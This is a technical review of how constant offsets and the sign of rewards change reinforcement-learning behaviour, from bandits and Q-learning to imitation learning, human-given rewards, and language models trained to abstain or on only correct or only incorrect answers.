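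A rate of 1, where the chance of trying another action shrinks like 1/t, is the dividing line for whether the agent is certain to try one eventually. If the chance is 1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12, and so on, the probability of never trying another action is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on. This product is 9/100 after 91 steps and keeps falling toward zero, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. If the chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/t raised to a fixed power above 1, the product can stay above zero, as it did in the halving example.

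With positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, because the chance of trying something else shrinks exponentially as the agent repeats an action. Using the policy's current average reward as the baseline lowers the rate to exactly 1. When the agent picks one action 99% of the time, the average reward is close to that action's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the action's advantage is at most 0.01, so each repetition reinforces it very little. Once the agent tries a better action, the average rises above the first action's reward, and the first action starts to receive penalties.

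Natural policy gradient has unbounded variance with or without this baseline, so Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. They prove that with the baseline, the method converges to the best action with probability 1, given suitable step sizes. GRPO's group average estimates the same kind of baseline, but Mei and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent knows its true average reward.

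An agent that is certain to find the best action eventually can still take a very long time to do so. In one simulation, an agent chose among 20 actions, the best of which had an average reward of 0.97. The rewards were extremely noisy, and the agent started with an 88% probability of choosing an action whose average reward was 0.95. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million steps before it found the best action.

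### Ordinary policy gradients are less easily trapped

These permanent failures come from natural policy gradient, which most developers of language models don't use. Ordinary REINFORCE makes smaller updates as the sampled action's probability approaches 100%, which slows the policy's collapse onto one action. In the two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1, when the better arm's probability has fallen to 1%, another pull of the worse arm changes θ by −1.01 under natural policy gradient but only by −0.01 under ordinary REINFORCE.

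*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that the ordinary method reaches the best arm with a constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate, however large, without a baseline. The proof covers bandits with bounded rewards and no ties between arms. Even if the agent samples a bad arm at every step, the probability of choosing a different arm shrinks no faster than 1/t, which is slow enough to guarantee that the agent eventually tries one. Adding a constant to every reward keeps the rewards bounded and creates no ties, so the guarantee also holds for rewards of 2 and 1, or of −1 and −2.

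The guarantee applies only in the long run, and offsets still affect what happens in a limited time. When Chung and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient on the three-armed bandit, with equal starting probabilities and 40 runs per setting, some runs with the low baseline failed to reach the best arm before training ended, while all runs with the other baselines reached it. The same braking effect also slows escape from a bad arm, since an agent that has nearly settled on one rarely samples anything that could move it away.

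They also tested agents that move around a grid, where the baseline applies to the total reward from a position onward. In a 5 × 5 grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a farther one worth 1, higher baselines made ordinary policy gradient more likely to learn to reach the better goal. With negative baselines, agents learned faster but sometimes settled on the nearby goal. Very high baselines added enough noise to worsen performance.

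The results were more mixed on a larger grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Under natural policy gradient, the agent could not reach any goal within the time limit when the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance baseline. Higher baselines gave better returns and more varied behavior, although the policies never quite settled on the best route. Under ordinary policy gradient, equal shifts up and down gave similar results. When the researchers scaled the shifts to match the size of the advantages, the higher baseline again gave more varied behavior but lower returns. They write that they do not fully understand the differences between the two methods.

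A low baseline therefore affects variety more consistently than it affects performance. It tends to make behavior narrow sooner, and whether that helps or hurts performance depends on how good the agent's early choices are.

### Offsets as starting expectations

Adding a constant to every reward can change how a value-based agent explores, even if the agent never computes a baseline or an advantage. Q-learning, a popular value-based method, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate is called a Q-value. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, and a reward two steps later for about 98%.

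Suppose a developer adds c to every reward in a task that never ends. Every true Q-value then changes by

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2 c+\cdots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, every true value falls by 100. The best action is still the best because all the values fall equally. But a neural network's predictions usually start near zero, so the shift makes them 100 higher relative to the true values. When the agent tries an action, that action's estimate drops toward its true value. Untried actions still have estimates near zero and now look better, so the agent tries them next. Adding 1 to every reward instead makes estimates rise for the actions the agent has tried, so it tends to stay with them.

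Raising all rewards makes a Q-learning agent stick with what it has tried, and lowering them makes it try something else. Policy-gradient methods show the same pattern for a different reason. The offset matters there because random samples do not balance out, whereas in Q-learning it matters because of the agent's initial estimates and would have the same effect without randomness.

### Step penalties and goal rewards

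A developer who wants an agent to find the shortest route to a goal can give it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, or a reward of -1 for every step until it arrives. Both schemes make the shortest route the best one, although the first does so only with a discount factor below 1. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that the choice between them can determine whether an agent finds the goal in a reasonable time.

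An agent starts in a corridor of 20 rooms, with the goal beyond the last one. Each room has two unmarked doors, one to the next room and one back to the start. If the only reward is at the goal and all Q-values start at zero, the agent's estimates don't change until it first reaches the goal. If it breaks ties at random, it must pick the right door 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. With a penalty of 1 per step, each door it tries becomes less attractive than untried ones, and it reaches the goal in fewer than 700 steps even with bad luck.

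Koenig's doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), describes how the expected number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states (the rooms, in this example) when there are goal rewards and estimates start at zero, while with step penalties the worst case grows only polynomially. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives the polynomial bound as O(n³), meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, n.

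They also showed that no method that starts without knowing where actions lead can improve on this order of growth across all layouts. In one layout, any such method can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. In some other layouts, an agent that builds a map as it goes has a worst case that grows like n², while plain Q-learning's grows like n³.

The O(n³) bound requires that each action always has the same result, that the agent can get from any state to any other and recognize which state it is in, and that the environment stays the same over time. The contrast with goal rewards is greatest in environments like the corridor, where one wrong move can undo a lot of progress. Koenig notes that even inefficient search methods do well in many standard test problems, such as grids where the agent can reverse every move.

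Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the starting estimates also makes exploration tractable, even without penalties. An agent that receives only goal rewards can start by expecting a high reward from every action, then lower its estimates for actions that lead nowhere. Either a step penalty or an optimistic start can help by making each fruitless attempt fall short of the agent's estimate.

### Reward shifts in deep networks

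Koenig and Simmons studied agents that store each estimate separately in a table. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same reasoning works for neural networks. They ran Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning, on five tasks where rewards are rare: four mazes and a game in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration.

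Sun and colleagues' most revealing test used Random Network Distillation, which gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as a state becomes familiar. DQN performed worse with this bonus than without it. They argue that an always-positive bonus raises the reward for everything the agent does, which makes untried actions look poor by comparison. When they shifted the bonus down by 1 or 1.5 so that it was always negative, the agent did better than plain DQN. Subtracting a constant left the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar states unchanged.

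Positive shifts helped when the agent couldn't explore. In offline training, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, so it can't test actions that its network overrates. A positive shift makes unrecorded actions look worse than recorded ones. Sun and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots on 10,000 recorded steps, using two offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL. With BCQ, shifts of +8, +20 and +50 all improved the results. With CQL, which already gives low estimates to unfamiliar actions, the best shift varied by task. On one hopping dataset, +1 worked better than +8, while on one walking dataset, +50 worked better than +8. Negative shifts made learning worse.

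They also trained three value networks on the same experience, one for each reward shift (−0.5, 0 and +0.5), and picked one at random to guide the policy. This method beat TD3, a standard algorithm, on all five simulated robots tested. It also beat a version with three unshifted networks on most of them, so the gain did not come only from having more networks.

This agrees well with the theory, but the theory is less exact for networks than for tables. In a table, an untried action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. A network shares parameters between actions, so lowering the estimate for one action may also lower the estimates for similar ones, removing some of the optimism before the agent can act on it. Sun and colleagues assume that predictions for very unfamiliar actions stay near zero. They also say that no theory yet exists for choosing the size of the shift, and the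 CQL results suggest the size can matter a great deal.

### Removing the offset

An offset also gives a value network more to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states in which one transition pays 3 and the others pay nothing, for an average reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Each value consists almost entirely of the same constant, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but only the small differences between the values matter for choosing actions. An error of even 2% in the estimates can hide which state is best.

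Their remedy, reward centering, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before learning. In the three-state loop, this leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Policy-gradient baselines work similarly, but centering changes the numbers the value network has to predict.

Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a queueing problem. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive at a group of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the typical size of the learned values near the end of training.

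| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

The first three uncentered values fit an average reward of roughly 2.4 to 2.7 per step, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the same calculation would give about 2,700, so the agent had probably learned only about half of the constant when training ended. Performance got worse at high discount factors without centering, but not with it.

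The researchers then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queueing problem. Ordinary Q-learning's learning curves differed substantially across the offsets, although the best policy was the same in all five versions. With centering, the curves were similar. The same thing happened with both a linear model and a neural network in a game where the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit.

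This is some of the most direct evidence that offsets affect learning because of how the algorithm handles them. All five versions of the queueing problem involve the same decision and give the agent the same information about which actions are better, though one gives a positive reward for every job, even a rejected one, and another never gives a reward above zero. When the algorithm removes the constant, the agent learns in much the same way from all five. Removing it should also remove most of the extra exploration that a negative shift produces, so developers who rely on that effect would need another source of exploration.

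Centering has also worked with other algorithms. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that it improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested, with an average gain of 10.76% in reward per step on a set of simulated robots. All the tasks continued indefinitely. Naik and colleagues warn against using centering where an episode can end, because subtracting a constant from every reward may then change which policy is best.

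## Experiments where the agent can stop or decline to answer

Suppose an agent can leave a room at once or stay for 100 steps, and leaving ends the task with no further reward. If the reward is +1 for each step in the room, staying gives a total of 100 and leaving gives 0, so the best policy is to stay. If the reward is −1 for each step, staying gives −100, so the best policy is to leave. The two schemes differ only by an offset of 2 per step. An offset doesn't change the best policy in bandits or in tasks that never end, but it does here because the agent receives it 100 times if it stays and never if it leaves.

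Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cN to the total reward of an episode that lasts N steps. A positive constant therefore favors long episodes, and a negative one short episodes. The sign of the reward normally doesn't matter in itself, but it does here because the agent gets zero for every step after the episode ends.

### Imitating an expert

Developers can introduce such an offset without noticing. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's recorded actions from the agent's, and the agent gets higher rewards for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, the reward is usually one of these:

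| Reward | Sign | Value when D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | +0.69 |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 |

All three formulas rank actions in the same order. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that an always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias), while an always-negative one encourages it to end the episode early (termination bias).

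They give an example with two rooms and a goal. The expert walks from room 1 to room 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go back to room 1 once before finishing. The move from room 1 to room 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for that move. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3. With the always-positive reward, the rewards for these moves are 0.69 and 1.10, and the reward for the step back, which the expert never takes, is about zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward for taking the detour than for imitating the expert.

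The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They used a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward for everything it did and had no demonstrations to learn from. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, much of it just by staying upright, and did better than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

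The same reward failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the formula that can take either sign, agents often learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes their clumsy actions from the expert's, so most rewards are negative.

To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. They treated the end as an "absorbing state", which the agent enters and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. If that reward is r and the discount factor is γ, finishing adds γr/(1 − γ) to the agent's return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per step adds 9.9. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the human demonstrations.

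The absorbing-state method works less well when an episode can end in success or failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed. In another, either touching lava or reaching the goal ended the episode. Agents trained with their version of the method learned poor policies, as did agents trained with always-negative rewards. They argue that a large learned reward for finishing can hide the difference between finishing well and finishing badly. The method also requires changes to the environment, which aren't always possible.

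Jena and colleagues recommend the formula that can take either sign. They prove that it removes both biases if the discriminator is perfect, in which case each expert action gets a reward of R and any other action gets −R. If rewards are always positive and the discriminator is similarly perfect, looping yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and developers usually set γ close to 1. The proof doesn't cover the start of training, when Kostrikov and colleagues saw the recommended formula produce mostly negative rewards.

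### The same task with +1 and −1

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks designed to detect these biases. The agent can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state and end the episode early. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The researchers ran each algorithm 15 times per task and gave the imitation algorithms demonstrations from an optimal expert.

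Two of three public implementations of GAIL matched the expert when the reward for each step was +1 and did worse than random behavior when it was −1. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one version of the task could therefore judge any of the three excellent or useless, depending on the version.

One algorithm learned its reward from comparisons between short clips of behavior. All the clips were the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step would change their totals equally and not affect any comparison. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and performance varied from expert to random between runs.

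### Agents trained by praise and criticism

People who reward an agent by hand tend to give more praise than criticism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the underpowered car up its hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave more praise than criticism.

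This is a problem if the task ends at a goal. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and collect slightly more praise than criticism on each lap. Without discounting, circling forever yields infinite total reward, which no finite reward at the goal can exceed. With γ = 0.99, a circle that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step is still worth about 50. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

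They first tested it with the 19 trainers of the car. From each trainer's feedback they built a model that predicted how much reward that person would give for any action, then trained new agents on its predictions with different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. The same happened for 18 of the models with γ = 0.99. The failing agents generally collected more predicted reward than the successful ones. But the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead.

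The next experiment removed this difference by having people train agents that used the discount factor being tested. Workers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, each randomly assigned to one of five discount factors from 0 to 1.

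Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any that did. In 35 of the 42 reward models, the robot could follow at least one circuit with a positive total reward. Half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism had still created such a circuit. One trainer, whose robot used a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

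The comparison of praise ratios shows only a correlation, since trainers changed their feedback in response to the robot. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested the effect better by changing what happened at the goal. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and kept collecting reward, so finishing no longer cut off future praise. With 107 new trainers, success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99.

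Planning ahead now helped. Of the 19 robots that had learned the route with γ = 0.99, 18 could also reach the water from all ten test cells off the route. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found another. Only one robot did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

Making all feedback negative would also eliminate positive circuits, but Knox and Stone rejected this approach because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good. If a robot could end the task by falling down a hole, constant negative feedback could teach it to jump in.

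Even when the task had no end, the robot was slower to find the water if it updated its estimates mainly for nearby cells, as many practical algorithms do. It took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 when it updated all cells equally. Its estimates started at zero, so praise discouraged exploration in the same way as a positive reward shift does in Q-learning.

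### When "I don't know" pays

A language model that can say "I don't know" also has a choice between continuing and stopping. Suppose its answer to a question has probability p of being right. Answering is worth p times the reward for a right answer plus 1 − p times the reward for a wrong one. It beats abstaining when p exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

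If a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 1/2. More generally, if the penalty for a wrong answer is w and the other two rewards stay the same, this threshold is w/(1 + w), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If abstaining and a wrong answer earn the same reward, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. This is the case in much ordinary training on checkable answers, where both earn 0.

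Adding a constant to all three rewards leaves the threshold unchanged, because the model gives exactly one response whether it answers or abstains. The threshold depends on where the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for a wrong answer and a right one. The room example differs because the offset applies to staying but not to leaving. Changing the reward for answers but not for abstentions would similarly shift the threshold.

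### Two rewards compared

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models with GRPO on factual questions. The binary reward gave +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward gave 0 for abstaining. The table shows average results on four sets of questions for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Llama 3.1 | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
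|---|---|---|---|
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. When the model answered from memory, the binary reward also raised the rate of wrong answers ("hallucinations" in the paper) by about ten percentage points. With documents, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by about 8 points and the rate of wrong answers by 29 points compared with the binary reward. When the ternary model answered, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the binary model. The other model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

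The binary reward suppresses abstention because GRPO compares each attempt's score with its group's average. If a group contains a right answer, an abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1 and nothing changes, so abstaining never becomes more likely. Under the ternary reward, abstaining still becomes less likely in groups where most attempts are right, but it becomes more likely in groups where all the other attempts are wrong.

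Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward on one of the question sets. According to the formula, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. They conclude that 0 works best, but their main score also gives an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so it favors a model trained on those values. If the score gave an abstention 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, about 51.6 to 49.2.

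### Collapse into constant abstention

The ternary reward is less reliable than these results suggest. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Accuracy dropped early in training while abstention rose quickly. With batches of 64, Llama soon answered "I don't know" to everything, so all the answers in each group earned the same reward and learning stopped. Larger batches prevented this complete collapse, but accuracy still fell early.

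Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these make up most of the groups from which the model can learn about abstaining. Suppose seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention. The abstention's advantage is +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get among seven wrong ones. The size of the abstention reward makes no difference in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A reward of −0.9 would produce the same advantage as a reward of 0 or 0.9.

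Dividing by the standard deviation can teach the model to abstain when it should answer. With an abstention reward of −0.9, the threshold is 5%, so a model with a 10% chance of being right should answer. But there is a 48% chance that seven attempts at such a question all fail, and an abstention alongside them then gets an advantage of +2.65. Otherwise it gets only a small penalty, so its average advantage is about +1.1. Without the division, the average would be about −0.09, which correctly discourages abstaining.

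Normalization is probably not the whole explanation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where abstaining earned a reward of 0. Before training, Llama got 39% of the questions right and 55% wrong, for an average reward of about −0.17, so abstaining on everything would have immediately improved its reward. The best policy is to abstain selectively, but a model has to learn which questions it can answer, and it may learn to abstain on everything first.

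The remedy makes the reward depend on the group of attempts. If any attempt is right, abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first training stage, half the questions use a simpler reward that gives 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for all questions.

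| Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right answers 1, all else 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The method regained about 8 points of accuracy compared with the ternary reward, but it also gave 5 points more wrong answers. The mixture in the first stage was necessary because when all the questions used the simpler reward, the model stopped abstaining completely. The second stage then could not restore abstention, since there were no abstentions left to reward.

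*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another side effect of changing the abstention reward under GRPO. Suppose a group contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.67 lowers the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, because the group's average and standard deviation both increase. Encouraging abstention on a hard question thus weakens the reinforcement for solving it. Pan and colleagues instead adjust the abstention's advantage after normalization, which leaves the other advantages unchanged. Their method beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, but they trained each method only once, so the benefit is uncertain.

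### Varying the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests four different rewards for abstaining on medical questions with four possible answers plus "I don't know". Right answers got +1 and wrong ones −1. The models were Granite, with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4 billion. The thresholds in the table are calculated from the formula above.

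| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The results fit the formula well. A random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never better than guessing at a threshold of 25%, and neither model abstained there. Granite answered slightly less than half of the questions correctly before training. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold moved from below its average accuracy to just above it. A model that could not distinguish easy questions from hard ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining at that point.

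Qwen3 changed more gradually and was better at choosing which questions to answer. At the highest abstention reward, 82% of its answers were correct, compared with about two thirds before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but Granite's jump is far too large for that.

On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite never abstained after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25. It had said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so with eight attempts per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then tried training the model on demonstrations in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", before reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5. The resulting model abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared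 with the model before any training, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

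## Language models trained only on their correct or only on their incorrect answers

Training on checkable answers normally uses a model's right and wrong answers together, so the results don't show what each kind contributes. Several teams have discarded one kind before every update and compared the resulting models. Training only on right answers and training only on wrong ones differ by just a constant added to the reward, so on average they push the model in the same direction. Any lasting difference must come from finite samples, the optimizer or the network's limits.

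### Accuracy in one attempt and in many

Researchers usually score these models with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore adds almost nothing to pass@1 but has a 92% chance of counting toward pass@256.

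A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. One that solves every problem 5% of the time scores 5% at pass@1 and nearly 100% at pass@256. To estimate the measure, researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

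They then average this over all problems. A high pass@256 can partly reflect luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

### Similar accuracy, different variety

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. In each round, the model answered each of 1,024 problems eight times. They used only the correct answers for training in one run and only the incorrect ones in another. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem.

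| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted (0.1 for right answers, −1 for wrong) | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the negative-only model came within a point of PPO and GRPO at pass@1, although it never trained on a correct answer, and it kept all of the original model's pass@256. The positive-only model gained almost as much at pass@1 but lost nearly six points at pass@256, and the original model overtook it with as few as four attempts. Entropy on the test problems fell quickly in the positive-only run and stayed close to its original level in the negative-only run, with PPO and GRPO in between.

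The AIME results are weaker evidence. The test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap at pass@256 comes from three problems, and positive-only training had the best pass@1. All the models also used the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. A higher temperature might have restored some of the positive-only model's variety, which would mean the alternative solutions had become rarer but had not disappeared.

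Training on both correct and incorrect answers can also reduce variety. GRPO lowered pass@256 on MATH, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that ordinary training on both kinds of answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks. This happened partly because, as the model became better at some problems, it assigned less probability to correct solutions of others.

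Much of the gap between the two runs probably comes from problems the model has already mastered. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, negative-only training does nothing. Positive-only training makes those eight solutions more likely and other correct solutions, which the model didn't sample, less likely. The bandit agents with low baselines similarly settled on whatever they had tried first.

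The runs also used different numbers of answers. Each round produced 8,192 answers, so if three quarters were right, positive-only training used 6,144 of them and negative-only training used 2,048. The problems differed too, because negative-only training included those on which every attempt failed, which GRPO ignores, and positive-only training included those on which every attempt succeeded. The two methods produced different models, but because of these other differences, the experiment doesn't show that the sign of the reward alone was responsible.

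### Conflicting results on the same model

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem. It calculated GRPO's advantages for the whole group first, then removed the negative ones in one run and the positive ones in the other, so neither run learned from groups whose answers were all right or all wrong.

They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned long step-by-step reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and average accuracy across four test sets that the researchers consider outside the training domain.

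| Training | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: other domains | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Both signs | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Negative-only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Positive-only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

Training only on incorrect answers roughly matched training on both correct and incorrect ones, while training only on correct answers did worse and lowered the larger model's AIME score. The smaller model also coped best with distracting text in the prompt after training only on incorrect answers. Training cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and some of the benefit came from learning to finish within that limit, which had little to do with mathematics. When the AIME test used the same limit, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.3 to 51.7 after training on both kinds of answers and to 51.0 after training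 only on incorrect ones.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model and got the opposite result. Training on only correct or only incorrect answers damaged the model's reasoning, and the damage grew as training went on. Its reasoning improved only when it trained on both. They used different problems, allowed answers twice as long, and took 16 smaller steps on each batch of data.

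The length of training may matter most. Mu and colleagues stopped each run when performance levelled off, whereas Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps regardless. Zhu and colleagues also report that negative-only training makes a model noticeably worse if it continues for hundreds of steps. But the two experiments on this model differ in too many ways to confirm this.

In all three models that Tang and colleagues tested, either sign alone did worse than both together. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each sign helped somewhat. Negative-only training matched combined training at pass@32 but didn't beat it. The failures were most dramatic with Qwen3-8B-Base, which had received no training beyond its initial training on text:

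- With positive-only training, its reward fell sharply and then recovered as the model learned to guess the answer without showing any reasoning.
- With negative-only training, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and some of its output turned into garbled text.

Tang and colleagues say negative-only training encourages discovery, because it produced the largest share of short token sequences that the model had never written before. Positive-only training produced the largest share of sequences from earlier correct answers. However, the share of new sequences can't distinguish new ideas from nonsense, since garbled text also consists of new sequences.

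### What the model already knows

Penalties don't give the model a better answer, so they should work best when it can already produce one. Zhu and colleagues created such a case by training Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which skips long reasoning. In its "thinking" mode, which writes out that reasoning, the model already scored 94.5 on MATH at pass@1. Negative-only training raised the non-thinking score to 94.0 and GRPO raised it to 93.9, both close to the thinking-mode score. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH.

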